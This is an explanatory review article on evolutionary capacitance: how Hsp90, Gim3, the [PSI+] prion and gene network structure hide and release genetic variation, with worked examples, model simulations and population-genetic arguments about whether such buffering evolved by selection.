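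The result is consistent with cryptic variation existing and being useful. In the invented population, 100 buffered mutations survive selection, and a shortage of Hsp90 would still reveal them. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues accept that such a release might help populations adapt, but they reject the inference that Hsp90 makes organisms more robust to mutations in general.

### Changes in rank and changes in spread

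Buffering and potentiation were a small part of Hsp90's effect on the yeast lines. The invented trait values below show two ways three lines could respond when Hsp90 is impaired.

| Line | Hsp90 working | Impaired, with a change in spread | Impaired, with a change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Geneticists call the pattern line spreading when the lines stay in the same order but move further apart, as expected when a buffer is lost. In line crossing, lines A and C swap ranks and the overall variation stays the same. Hsp90 then has a large effect on individual lines but is neither a buffer nor a potentiator for the group.

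Real traits usually show a mixture, which simple algebra can separate. Let s₁ be the standard deviation between lines when Hsp90 works, s₂ the standard deviation when it is impaired, and r the correlation between the lines' values in the two states. The variance of the lines' responses is then

(s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r).

The squared difference is the contribution of spreading, and the rest is the contribution of crossing. In a typical trait of the mutation accumulation lines, crossing made up more than 99 percent of the interaction. Spreading had a somewhat larger share in the natural collections, but crossing still made up most of the interaction.

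These percentages make changes in spread look smaller than they are, because the formula squares the difference between the standard deviations. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9 and the correlation is 0.5, spreading contributes 0.01 and crossing 0.9. Spreading is about 1 percent of the total, even though the variance between lines has fallen by 19 percent. So crossing can dominate even when there is a noticeable tendency towards potentiation.

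Selection can also make crossing look like buffering. Five genotypes might have trait values of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 when Hsp90 works, and of 0, 4, −2, −4 and 2, in the same order, when it is impaired. The range is 8 units in both states. If selection favours intermediate values and removes the genotypes at −4 and 4, the survivors have a range of only 4 units while Hsp90 works. Impairing Hsp90 changes their values to 4, −2 and −4, a range of 8 units. The population appears to have lost a buffer, although Hsp90 did not reduce the range among the original five genotypes.

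### New mutations that need Hsp90

Leah Cowen and Susan Lindquist reported in 2005 that some new mutations are beneficial only with the help of Hsp90. They studied resistance to fluconazole, a drug that stops fungi from making ergosterol, a component of their membranes. The fungi make a toxic sterol instead. Mutations that disable the gene *ERG3* prevent the toxic sterol from forming, so the fungus can grow in the drug.

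Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026) summarize the yeast results in *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*. When Cowen and Lindquist exposed yeast to a high dose of fluconazole at once, all 12 of the resistant strains they sequenced had mutations in *ERG3*, and all depended on Hsp90 for their resistance. Three other strains, which had evolved under gradually rising doses, mostly had mutations in *PDR1* that make the cell pump out more of the drug. Their resistance did not depend on Hsp90.

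Calcineurin, rather than the mutant protein, needed Hsp90's help. According to Tawfeeq and colleagues' 2024 review, Hsp90 supports this signalling protein, which helps to control the response to drugs such as fluconazole. Through calcineurin, Hsp90 can affect many different resistance mutations.

These strains are a biased sample too. The yeast had working Hsp90 when the drug selected the survivors, so the experiment could not detect mutations that protect only cells short of Hsp90. Selection for a new trait picks out variants that Hsp90 potentiates, just as selection against change leaves behind variants that it buffers. A better test is to count resistant mutants at different levels of Hsp90. Cowen and Lindquist did this with *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects people, and obtained fewer when Hsp90 activity was low.

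A potentiated trait can later become independent of Hsp90, but the process differs from the one by which Waddington's flies lost their need for heat. *Protein Folding Sculpting Evolutionary Change*, a summary of work by Lindquist's group, says that selection can make a buffered trait permanent by bringing existing variants together, whereas a potentiated trait needs further new mutations. Resistance in *C. albicans* became less dependent on Hsp90 in this second way during an infection.

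Whether Hsp90 masks or potentiates mutations also matters for cancer treatment. One argument for giving patients Hsp90 inhibitors was that tumours mutate quickly and need Hsp90 to mask the damage. The yeast results weaken that argument, though Tawfeeq and colleagues note in their review that tumours with many mutations have more active chaperone genes. Potentiation suggests instead giving a low dose of an Hsp90 inhibitor with another drug, to make resistance to that drug less likely to evolve.

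### Natural variants in yeast

Jarosz and Lindquist (2010), in *Hsp90 and Environmental Stress Transform the Adaptive Value of Natural Genetic Variation*, studied variants already present in diverse yeasts. Inhibiting Hsp90 often improved or worsened a strain's growth under particular conditions. High temperature had similar effects. The variants responsible were in both protein-coding sequences and the DNA that controls genes. In a cross between two strains, buffering and potentiation were about equally common.

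Jarosz and Lindquist call these traits "frequently adaptive", but they measured growth in the laboratory. Their cross gave a more even balance of buffering and potentiation than the 78 recombinant lines, where potentiation was more common. The two experiments used different traits, and a single ratio of buffering to potentiation need not hold for all of them.

This work identified the *PDR8* allele that makes yeast resistant to a bile salt only when Hsp90 is working. Inhibiting Hsp90 doesn't change other traits that depend on *PDR8*, so the Pdr8 protein seems to work without Hsp90. Hsp90 probably acts on some other gene that resistance also requires.

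Christopher Jakobson, José Aguilar-Rodríguez and Daniel Jarosz later mapped natural variants precisely enough to identify individual DNA letters. They found more than 1,000 associations between these variants and traits that depended on Hsp90. Variants in regulatory DNA, which Hsp90 probably affects through client kinases and transcription factors, contributed the most. Tawfeeq and colleagues report especially strong effects just upstream of the point where the cell starts to copy a gene. Other variants lay in the parts of genes that the cell copies into RNA but does not translate into protein.

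In *Differential Hsp90-dependent gene expression is strain-specific and common among yeast strains*, Hung, Liao and colleagues (2023) found further evidence for this regulatory route. When they inhibited Hsp90 in five diverse strains, the activity of many genes changed in some strains but not in others. The amount or activity of certain transcription factors also changed to different degrees across strains, which could explain some of these differences. If Hsp90 alters the supply of a transcription factor, a variant in the DNA where that factor binds may have a larger or smaller effect, so the same mechanism could produce both buffering and potentiation.

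Protein folding still matters for some mutations. In *HSP90 Shapes the Consequences of Human Genetic Variation*, Karras, Yi and colleagues (2017) analysed data on more than 1,500 disease-causing human mutations. Mutations whose proteins interacted more with Hsp90 tended to have milder effects. The researchers also studied Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder of DNA repair, and found that Hsp90 buffers some mutations in the gene *FANCA*. *These ‘master’ proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (Ball, 2026) reports that at 39 to 40°C, the temperature of a fever, cells with these mutations became more vulnerable to chemicals that damage DNA. This is good evidence that Hsp90 buffers particular harmful mutations, but it cannot show how often, because doctors had discovered these mutations through the diseases they cause.

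### The search for other buffers

Before the Hsp90 experiment, Richardson and colleagues had tested another candidate buffer, a histone variant called H2A.Z. Histones are the proteins around which DNA winds. Richardson's group deleted the gene for H2A.Z, *HTZ1*, in mutation accumulation lines of yeast. The deletion changed the effects of many new mutations, but cells with H2A.Z were no more robust to mutation than cells without it. Given both results, Geiler-Samerotte and her co-workers asked whether any single gene makes an organism more robust to mutations throughout the genome.

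Experiments with bacteria had given more support to buffering. In one set of mutation accumulation experiments, bacteria with many mutations made more of the chaperones DnaK and GroEL. Extra GroEL improved the growth of the mutants but not of their ancestors, so it probably compensated for the mutations. In another experiment, researchers repeatedly mutated genes for particular enzymes, and the enzymes tolerated more mutations when the cells had extra GroEL. Chaperones can therefore buffer new mutations, even though Hsp90 did not do so on balance in the yeast lines.

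Frickel and colleagues (2024), in *Genes involved in protein folding and chromatin organization buffer genetic variation*, searched almost the whole yeast genome for genes that act as buffers. They took about 5,000 strains, each lacking a different gene, and mutated them at random with ultraviolet light. If the missing gene was a buffer, the mutations should make growth more variable in that strain than in others. They measured 1.8 million mutated strains and identified a small set of genes, including *GIM3*, *SSA2*, *HOG1* and *FKH2*. Deleting these genes increased the effects of both new mutations and standing variation, and some of the mutations became beneficial.

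Most of the genes that Frickel's group identified help to fold proteins or organize chromatin, but only 7 of the 63 yeast genes classed as chaperones had a significant buffering effect. The screen does not overturn the result for Hsp90. Yeast has two genes for Hsp90 and can live with either, so deleting one gene at a time never removes the protein. The two groups also measured different traits. Geiler-Samerotte's group measured cell shape, while Frickel's group measured growth, which most mutations with any effect make worse.

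### Gim3 and drug resistance

The 2026 study of *GIM3*, one of the strongest candidates from the screen, shows how hard it can be to classify a gene as a buffer. The Gim3 protein is part of prefoldin, a chaperone complex that helps fold the proteins of the cell's internal skeleton. The researchers put *GIM3* on a small ring of DNA that they could later make the cells lose. They treated the yeast with a chemical that caused roughly 100 mutations per genome, then spread cells with and without *GIM3* on a high dose of fluconazole.

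Cells with *GIM3* produced 4.2 times as many colonies as cells without it. Without the chemical treatment, no colonies grew on fluconazole, and losing *GIM3* did not make unmutated yeast more sensitive to it. Gim3 therefore seems to help new mutations enable yeast to grow in the drug. Because the comparison includes mutated cells both with and without Gim3, it avoids the bias of testing only mutants that arose with the chaperone present.

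The researchers next removed *GIM3* from colonies that had grown with it. Growth on fluconazole declined in 182 of 217 colonies with the normal gene and in 337 of 429 with an overactive version, or 80 percent overall. (The paper gives 87.5 percent for the overactive version, but its counts work out at 79 percent.) The high proportion of colonies that needed Gim3 is less surprising than the difference in colony numbers, because these colonies had grown with Gim3 present.

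Most of the mutants were tolerant of the drug rather than fully resistant. In a test of 35 of them, Gim3 raised the concentration needed to stop growth in only three. But nearly all grew slowly above that concentration, and they grew less there after losing *GIM3*.

Of 44 strains that depended strongly on Gim3, 23 had mutations in *ERG3*. The researchers tested two of the mutant Erg3 proteins, and both broke down faster without Gim3, while the normal protein did not. Faster breakdown may not fully explain the dependence on Gim3, because yeast with no Erg3 at all can also grow in fluconazole. One mutant had almost no Erg3 activity and withstood high doses with or without Gim3. The other kept some activity, and the dose that halved its growth fell from 32 to 16 micrograms per millilitre when it lost Gim3. Other genes probably contribute, especially in strains without *ERG3* mutations.

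A slower form of selection gave mixed results. The researchers let 76 yeast populations evolve in a lower dose of fluconazole for about 35 generations, then deleted *GIM3* in one clone from each population.

| Conditions | Grew worse without *GIM3* | Grew better | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose of fluconazole | 33 | 15 | 28 |
| No drug | 23 | 35 | 18 |

Gim3 helped fewer than half of the clones grow in the drug and slowed the growth of a fifth of them. Without the drug, losing *GIM3* improved growth in more clones than it harmed. Whether Gim3 helps or hinders growth therefore depends on both the mutations and the environment.

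### Whether to call these genes buffers

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues suggest dropping the words "buffer" and "potentiator" and describing epistasis instead. They consider the terms circular, since a protein that buffers some variants and potentiates others "buffers what it buffers". Schell and colleagues' alternative, "global modifier", means only that a gene changes the effects of many variants. Some Hsp90 researchers now use the term, including Aguilar-Rodríguez, Jakobson and Jarosz in the title of their 2024 review, *The Hsp90 molecular chaperone as a global modifier of the genotype-phenotype-fitness map*.

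Tawfeeq and colleagues defended the term "buffer gene" the same year. Almost every gene interacts with some others, so they reserve the term for genes that influence an exceptionally broad set of alleles or mutations. They do not require that buffering be the gene's main function or that selection favoured it. Researchers can screen for genes that meet this definition, which separates a few influential genes from thousands of others.

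It does not say how broad the set must be. Kevin Verstrepen, who led the genome-wide screen and is an author of the 2024 review, told Ball that the threshold is "a bit of an arbitrary cut-off". The term "global modifier" has the same problem, because someone must still decide how many variants a gene must influence to count as global.

A more serious problem is that the definition also covers potentiation. This causes confusion in the Gim3 study. On food without fluconazole, mutated cells formed smaller colonies when they lacked *GIM3*, and Tawfeeq and colleagues describe this as potentiation. But if the mutations do more harm without Gim3, then Gim3 was buffering them in the narrower sense. The narrower terms avoid this confusion if researchers say which variants and which trait they mean.

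## Mathematical models of how buffering and release could evolve

Even if biologists agreed on what to call genes like the one for Hsp90, they would still have to explain why organisms hide and release variation at all. They have offered four explanations:

1. Selection favoured capacitors because the release of variation helps populations adapt. Masel argues that lineages able to switch release on and off have an advantage over lineages that cannot, even if release is usually harmful.
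2. Selection favoured buffering against heat, poor food and accidents of development, and the same mechanisms happen to buffer mutations too. Biologists call this congruent evolution.
3. Complex gene networks come to resist mutation without any selection for a particular phenotype, and damage to almost any gene in them reveals variation.
4. Cells need Hsp90 to fold kinases and receptors, and its effects on variation are a by-product of that work.

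For short, these are the evolvability, environmental, network and folding explanations. More than one could be true. For example, cells could have acquired Hsp90 for protein folding, and selection for evolvability could later have changed how easily Hsp90 runs short.

### A model gene network

In 1996 Andreas Wagner modelled development as a network of genes that switch one another on and off. A gene's state is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. A table of weights gives the effect of each gene on every gene in the network, including itself. Positive weights activate and negative weights repress. Espinosa-Soto, Martin and Wagner (2010), in *Phenotypic robustness can increase phenotypic variability after non-genetic perturbations*, use this rule for the next state of gene i:

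sᵢ(t + 1) = sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

Here sⱼ(t) is the state of gene j at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of gene j's effect on gene i. Gene i is on at the next step if the weighted sum is positive and off if it is negative, much like a unit in a simple neural network. The weights are the genotype, and the phenotype is the state the network settles into. The starting state represents influences from outside the network, such as proteins from the mother.

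In the following invented network, genes 1 and 2 start off and gene 3 starts on, so the starting state is (−1, −1, +1).

| Gene | Weight from gene 1 | Weight from gene 2 | Weight from gene 3 | Weighted sum | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.2 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.3 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −1.4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.8 | +1 |

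After one update, gene 1 has switched on and the state is (+1, −1, +1). A second update changes nothing, so this state is the phenotype.

Now suppose a mutation changes the weight of gene 2's effect on gene 1 from −0.4 to −1.2. The first sum for gene 1 rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and the phenotype stays the same. But if gene 3 is missing, its contribution of 0.8 disappears. The sum is then −0.6 in the original network, where gene 1 stays off, and 0.2 in the mutant, where gene 1 switches on. The loss of gene 3 reveals the mutation's effect, although gene 3 is an ordinary activator and not a specialized buffer.

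### Robustness from stable development

Wagner found that such networks become less sensitive to mutation when selection favours a particular phenotype. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, tested whether this happens without such selection. They used networks of ten genes and replaced the on-off rule with a steep but smooth curve. Each population began as 500 copies of one random network that settled into a stable state, and evolved for 400 generations with mating and mutation. Networks that failed to settle within 100 steps died. The researchers measured sensitivity to mutation by replacing one weight at random and recording how far the final state moved.

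Sensitivity fell quickly under strong selection for the founder's phenotype. It fell about as fast under weaker selection, and when any phenotype was acceptable as long as the network reached a stable state. In the last case, phenotypes drifted far from the founder's, so selection was not preserving the founder's phenotype.

One possible reason is that parents with fragile networks lose more of their offspring. Siegal and Bergman removed this disadvantage by letting each pair produce offspring until one had a stable network, but robustness still evolved. The only remaining selection was the repeated removal of unstable networks, which seems to favour networks that mutations do not easily disturb.

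The effect was stronger in networks with more connections. In networks with about 75 percent of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent over the 400 generations. Densely connected networks were not especially robust at the start, but they responded more to selection for stability.

Siegal and Bergman admit that it is hard to think of a natural case in which development must be stable but its outcome does not matter. The closest example they suggest is a species that has just colonized a territory with almost unlimited resources. They argue, however, that selection for stability also operates when the outcome does matter, and may act faster than selection for a particular phenotype. They therefore think biologists should not assume that stabilizing selection on a trait caused its canalization.

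The result depends on how the model defines stability. Their model treats a network that cycles as a failure, so it would reject the gene network that times a fly's daily activity. Le Rouzic (2022), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, describes a 2018 study by Odorico and colleagues in which networks had to hold a state but did not have to reach it from a different one. Those networks evolved to resist mutations but became sensitive to environmental disturbance.

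### Knocking out genes in the model

If a whole network provides the buffering, losing any one of many different genes should weaken it. Bergman and Siegal (2003), in *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks*, tested this in 100 simulated populations. Each evolved for 400 generations under strong selection for one phenotype, until nearly all its members had it. They then removed each of the ten genes in turn from every individual. In 996 of the 1,000 comparisons, the population varied at least as much without the gene as with it, and the range of phenotypes was usually much wider.

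As in the Hsp90 experiments on standing variation, selection had already acted while all ten genes worked, so the result does not show that the missing genes protected the networks from mutation in general.

Another of Bergman and Siegal's tests avoids this bias. They disturbed the starting state of a single genotype and measured how much its final state varied. Of 500 random networks that had not yet evolved, 434 varied less when intact than with a gene missing. After evolution, 479 of 500 did. Intact networks therefore resist this kind of environmental disturbance better, and evolution strengthens the resistance.

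Data from real yeast are consistent with this result. Researchers had deleted single genes from otherwise identical strains and measured the activity of the remaining genes. Gene activity varied more across 53 deletion strains than across 63 control experiments, even for genes that showed no sign of being direct targets of the deleted ones. Strains with more variable gene activity also tended to grow more slowly, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

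Bergman and Siegal also tested whether knockouts speed up adaptation. They moved the optimum so that three of the ten genes had to change state, and let knockout mutations occur in some populations but not in others. The table shows the average number of generations populations took to reach the new optimum.

| Time under the old optimum | With knockout mutations | Without | Generations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
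| 400 generations | 314 | 391 | 77 |
| None | 379 | 461 | 82 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (P = 0.003, against 0.066 for the second). Bergman and Siegal took this to suggest that knockouts help only after a population has stored hidden variation. But knockouts saved slightly more time in populations that had stored none. Populations with 400 generations of stored variation adapted 65 to 70 generations sooner whether or not knockouts occurred. Knockouts and stored variation both seem to have helped, but these averages are no evidence that knockouts helped by releasing the stored variation.

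### Measuring canalization in Boolean networks

Boolean networks, a related family of models, can be used to measure canalization in networks that biologists have reconstructed from experiments. Each gene is either 0 or 1, and a logical rule replaces the weighted sum. By Stuart Kauffman's definition, a rule is canalizing if one value of one input fixes the output regardless of the other inputs.

Take the rule "gene 1 is on, or genes 2 and 3 are both on". If gene 1 is on, the output is on and the other two do not matter. If gene 1 is off, then gene 2 being off is enough to keep the output off. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, uses this rule as an example and reviews several ways to measure canalization:

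- Canalizing depth is the number of inputs that can fix the output in this step-by-step way. It is 3 here.
- Average sensitivity is the chance that flipping one random input changes the output. Flipping gene 1 matters in three quarters of cases, and flipping gene 2 or gene 3 in one quarter, so the average is 5/12, or 42 percent.
- Canalizing strength measures how often small sets of inputs fix the output together. It runs from 0, when every input always matters, to 1, when any single input can fix the output.
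- Input redundancy measures how often an input makes no difference because others have already settled the matter.

These measures usually agree, but not always. A rule that switches a gene on when at least two of its five inputs are on has no canalizing input, but its canalizing strength is 0.43, higher than the 0.34 of another five-input rule that has one.

Researchers measure the whole network's sensitivity to disturbances with the Derrida value, the average number of genes that differ after one step if one gene differs at the start. Disturbances die out if the value is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. In a random network where each gene has k inputs and a share p of outputs are on, the value is roughly 2kp(1 − p). When p is one half, the value is 1 with two inputs per gene and 1.5 with three. Canalizing rules lower the value because they make some connections irrelevant.

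The networks that experts built from experimental data consist almost entirely of canalizing rules, which become very rare among random rules as the number of inputs grows. Selection might explain the excess, but it might also arise because biologists may tend to write simple rules when they summarize a few experiments.

A weaker kind of canalization needs no such explanation. In *Canalization and symmetry in Boolean models for genetic regulatory networks*, Olson Reichhardt and Bassler count a rule as partially canalizing if it ignores at least one input under some conditions. Of the 16 possible rules with two inputs, 12 meet this definition, two have a fixed output, and the other two always depend on both inputs. With more inputs, nearly all possible rules are partially canalizing. Some buffering should therefore appear even in randomly assembled networks, as the network explanation predicts.

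All these measures concern changes in the state of a gene's inputs, not inherited differences between individuals. Kadelka considers it an open question which of them, if any, predicts the buffering Waddington had in mind.

### Why selection for genetic buffering is weak

A gene that only buffers mutations is useful only to individuals that carry harmful ones. Its advantage therefore cannot exceed the fitness that the population loses to mutation, known as the mutation load. Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that an individual without harmful mutations has a fitness of 1 and the population's average is 1 − L, where L is the load. A perfect buffer would give all its carriers a fitness of 1. But mutation also disables the buffer itself in a share μ_c of offspring. The buffer's advantage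 is then at most

(1 − μ_c)/(1 − L) − 1 ≈ L − μ_c.

The load is small because selection keeps harmful mutations rare in proportion to the damage they do. In an organism with one copy of each gene, a mutation that arises at rate μ and lowers fitness by s settles at a frequency of about μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by 10 percent settles at 1 in 10,000, and one that lowers it by 1 percent settles at 1 in 1,000. The average loss per individual is s × μ/s = μ, or 0.00001, in both cases. A buffer is therefore no more useful against more damaging mutations, because they are proportionally rarer.

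A perfect buffer for one gene therefore has no selective advantage if it mutates as often as the gene it protects. For n genes that affect fitness independently, the greatest possible advantage is about nμ − μ_c. With 100 genes, that is 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099, or about 0.1%.

Selection can act on an advantage only if it is larger than about 1 divided by the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation). Chance outweighs smaller advantages. Selection can therefore favor a perfect buffer for 100 genes only if the effective population is at least 1,000. A buffer that masks only a tenth of the damage has an advantage of about 0.00009, which requires an effective population of at least 11,000. Many species have populations that large, so selection for genetic buffering is possible, though weak.

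The structure of the network also affects the limit. If several genes can each do the same job alone, mutation does so little harm that a further buffer would have almost no benefit. If every gene in a pathway is essential, the load can be up to 2.7 times that of independent genes, but Proulx and Phillips found a clear increase only in a narrow range of conditions. Immigration can produce a much larger load. If 1 percent of each generation arrives with alleles unsuited to local conditions, the advantage of a gene that masks them could approach 0.01.

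Hsp90 affects so many genes that its limit could be well above the limit for 100 genes. But the calculation assumes that a buffer reduces the harm from new mutations, and in the yeast lines Hsp90 increased the effects of new mutations more often than it reduced them.

### Buffering against the environment

Selection for buffering against the environment does not depend on the mutation rate. If a heat wave reaches 10 percent of larvae and lowers their fitness by 5 percent, the average loss of fitness is 0.005. A gene that prevented this damage could have an advantage five times the limit for a gene that buffers against mutations in 100 genes. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* also contrasts environmental canalization, which natural selection easily explains, with genetic canalization, which is harder to account for.

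According to the environmental explanation, if the mechanisms that protect development from heat also protect it from mutations, strong selection for heat protection can produce mutation protection as a by-product. The best-known example is a computer model of RNA folding by Lauren Ancel and Walter Fontana. Selection for molecules that keep their shape despite small disturbances also made the shape resistant to mutation. Eventually the molecules stopped evolving because mutations no longer produced new shapes.

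Le Rouzic tested how strongly robustness to environmental disturbances and robustness to mutations are linked in model gene networks. He measured how much each network's gene activity changed after early and late environmental disturbances and after early and late mutations, and how steady it was when undisturbed. The five measures were substantially correlated, so selection on one would usually change the others. But they could evolve in different directions when he selected directly on particular measures. Congruent evolution is therefore plausible in this model but not inevitable.

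Robustness can also have opposite effects on individuals and populations. Espinosa-Soto and colleagues let populations of 200 networks evolve for 10,000 generations under strong selection for one phenotype. Some phenotypes resisted mutations better than others because more genotypes could produce them. Populations with the more resistant phenotypes produced a wider range of new phenotypes when the researchers disturbed gene activity. Mutations had accumulated without changing the phenotype, and the disturbance exposed their effects.

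### Release without an evolved buffer

Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner's 2004 theory explains why swapping two equally protective alleles can reveal hidden variation. It also applies to new environments, where a population can release hidden variation even if no mechanism has evolved to hide it, as long as mutations have different effects in different environments.

The following example uses two invented alleles in an organism with one copy of each gene. Each arises by mutation at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Selection favours the average value of a trait, so an allele reduces fitness in proportion to the square of its effect on the trait.

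| | Allele X | Allele Y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the old environment | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cost in the old environment | 0.1% | 10% |
| Frequency after long selection there | 1% | 0.01% |
| Effect in a new environment | 1 | 0.1 |

The average effect of the two alleles is the same in both environments, so neither environment makes the trait more sensitive to mutation. But selection has left 100 times as many copies of X as of Y. In the old environment, each allele contributes about 0.0001 to the trait's variance (its frequency times the square of its effect), for a total of 0.0002. In the new environment, X alone contributes about 0.01, so the total rises roughly fifty-fold.

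Hermisson and Wagner conclude in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness* that released variation is not sufficient evidence of canalization, which they define narrowly as buffering that selection favoured because it reduces variation. To establish canalization, researchers would have to show that a genotype is less sensitive to further disturbance than genotypes that differ from it by one mutation, have the same phenotype and are at least as fit.

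This argument removes one reason to believe that release evolved to help adaptation. It leaves open whether selection could also favour a gene that controls when release happens.

### A gene that switches release on and off

Masel modelled such a gene in *Evolutionary capacitance may be favored by natural selection* (2005). Each version of the gene reveals hidden variation at its own rate. Revealing it is usually harmful, but an occasional change in the environment makes it useful. Masel looked for the rate that can invade a population with any other rate more easily than the reverse.

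The best rate of revelation, and how strongly selection favours it, depend on the population size, N, and on θ, the rate of environmental changes that make revelation useful. Suppose such a change happens about once in 100,000 generations. In a population of 1 million, the best rate is around 1/N, or one in a million, so about one individual per generation reveals its hidden variation. A higher rate would do more harm, and with a lower rate the population might have no such individual when the environment changes. Selection for this rate is highly effective when N is far above 1/θ, which is 100,000 here. In a population of 10,000, the best rate is a little below θ (one in 100,000), and selection only weakly favours it over lower rates.

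In very small populations, selection opposes any revelation of hidden variation. The minimum population size at which selection favors revelation is usually small, and it grows only with the square root of the time between useful changes, so if these changes became 100 times rarer, the minimum would be ten times larger. Because the model includes chance events, it shows that selection for revelation can be strong enough to overcome random drift.

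Recombination, the mixing of genes during sexual reproduction, hinders the spread of other genes that promote variation. A mutator allele, which raises the mutation rate, can spread along with a useful mutation it caused. Recombination soon separates the two, and the mutation spreads alone while the mutator continues to cause harmful mutations. A variant that a capacitor reveals is harder to separate from the capacitor, because at first the variant has a visible effect only while release continues. This link disappears once the trait no longer depends on the capacitor.

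### The yeast prion [PSI+]

The best test case is [PSI+], the prion form of the yeast protein Sup35, which Masel uses as her worked example. Sup35 normally helps cells stop building a protein at a stop signal in the genetic message. In its prion form, Sup35 clumps together and less of it is available, so cells sometimes read past the stop signal. They then add extra amino acids to the end of the protein, encoded by DNA whose sequence had hardly mattered before.

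Daughter cells inherit the clumps, which gives selection time to favour a mutation that removes the stop signal and makes a useful extension permanent. The yeast can then lose the prion and regain normal Sup35 function while keeping the new trait. This process is genetic assimilation. A mutation that permanently damaged Sup35 would also reveal variants, but its harmful effects would remain after the yeast had adapted.

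Tyedmers, Madariaga and Lindquist (2008), in *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress*, estimated that roughly 25 percent of [PSI+] traits are advantageous. They reasoned that the case for an evolved capacitor would be stronger if stress made the prion more common, and Masel reports that it does. New traits are most likely to be useful under stress, but stress also makes proteins misfold and clump, so cells might switch more often under stress even if selection had never favoured it.

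[PSI+] is rare in wild strains, which suggests that it is usually harmful. Still, hidden variants may be less harmful than a random set of mutations. Masel points out that even normal cells occasionally read past a stop signal, so selection can act weakly on the sequence beyond it. Suppose that 1 percent of a variant's effect shows in normal cells and that the effective population size is 10,000, so selection can act on fitness reductions above 0.01 percent. A variant that would kill the cell when fully expressed lowers fitness in normal cells by 1 percent, and selection removes it. A variant that would lower fitness by 0.1 percent when fully expressed lowers it by only 0.001 percent in normal cells, and it can persist. Selection therefore removes the most harmful hidden variants and leaves those with small effects, from which adaptations usually come.

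Sex also makes it harder for selection to favour the ability to form [PSI+]. Yeast cells pass clumps of Sup35 to their offspring when they mate, so a lineage that rarely forms the prion can acquire it from one that does so often. Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]*, call alleles that benefit in this way "cheaters", because they avoid forming the prion when it is harmful. Using estimates of how often wild yeast have sex, they calculated that selection can still favour the ability to form [PSI+], but only if populations sometimes need adaptations that involve two genes at once.

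### Adaptations that need several mutations

Some adaptations may require several mutations that are harmful individually and useful only together. Sexual populations have particular trouble acquiring these adaptations. Selection keeps each mutation rare, so an individual with the full set usually mates with one that lacks it, and their offspring lose the combination.

Hidden mutations can become much more common before release. If three unlinked alleles each have a frequency of 0.1 percent, one egg or sperm in a billion carries all three. If each has a frequency of 20 percent, 8 in 1,000 do. Recombination can then bring the alleles together often enough for selection to favour them.

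In *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (2013), Trotter, Weissman and colleagues modelled this in two stages. They first calculated how common mutations become while selection against them is weak. They then exposed the mutations to full selection, with each one harmful alone but the whole set beneficial, and counted how often the set spread to every individual. They repeated this at least 100,000 times for each combination of conditions.

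A particular combination was less likely to succeed if it needed more mutations, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of mutations in each. Fifty hidden variants can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. Taking this into account, Trotter and colleagues found that a release of hidden variation could often lead to complex adaptations.

That conclusion depends heavily on how many combinations are useful. Trotter and colleagues assume that a set of four mutations is about as likely to be useful as a pair, and note that this assumption fails if the chance of being useful falls extremely fast as mutations are added. With 50 variants, there are about 12 times as many possible sets of four as sets of three. If a random set of four were 100 times less likely to be useful than a set of three, there would be fewer useful sets of four than useful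 sets of three.

In the model, the mutations also stay exposed until they have spread or disappeared. This may be realistic for a prion that lasts many generations or for a lasting environmental change, but it is doubtful for Hsp90, because a shortage tends to correct itself.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

All four explanations allow released variation to be useful, as the small-eye allele was for beetles in constant light, so finding more such cases will not show which explanation is right. Measuring how sensitive natural genotypes are to new mutations would be more informative. If selection favoured Hsp90 because it buffers mutations, natural versions of its gene should buffer new mutations better than slightly altered versions that fold the same client proteins equally well. The folding explanation predicts no such difference.

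Researchers could test the environmental explanation by selecting populations only for stable development under varying temperature or diet, and then introducing new mutations. If the populations also became more resistant to those mutations, that would support congruent evolution. The control lines would need equally strong selection for viable development, since Siegal and Bergman's model predicts that such selection alone increases resistance somewhat.

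The network explanation predicts that losing Hsp90 releases about as much hidden variation as equal damage to other well-connected genes. To test this, researchers could weaken many genes until each caused the same loss of growth, then compare how much hidden variation appeared. Masel notes that in one screen of deletions across the fly genome, Hsp90 was not among the sites that revealed hidden variation. If losing Hsp90 released much more variation than equal damage to other well-connected genes, that would favour an explanation specific to chaperones. It would not show that selection favoured the release, since a protein with so many clients would have wide effects anyway.

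The evolvability explanation needs evidence of natural alleles that change how often release happens and that spread because of the adaptations that follow. *A Gene's Ability to Buffer Variation Is Predicted by Its Fitness Contribution* says it is unclear whether such alleles exist. An increase in evolvability alone would not be enough, because Nelson and Masel found such an increase in simulations designed to rule out selection for evolvability (*Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*). When the environment changed, error rates temporarily rose and exposed normally unexpressed sequences to selection, which removed the more harmful ones.

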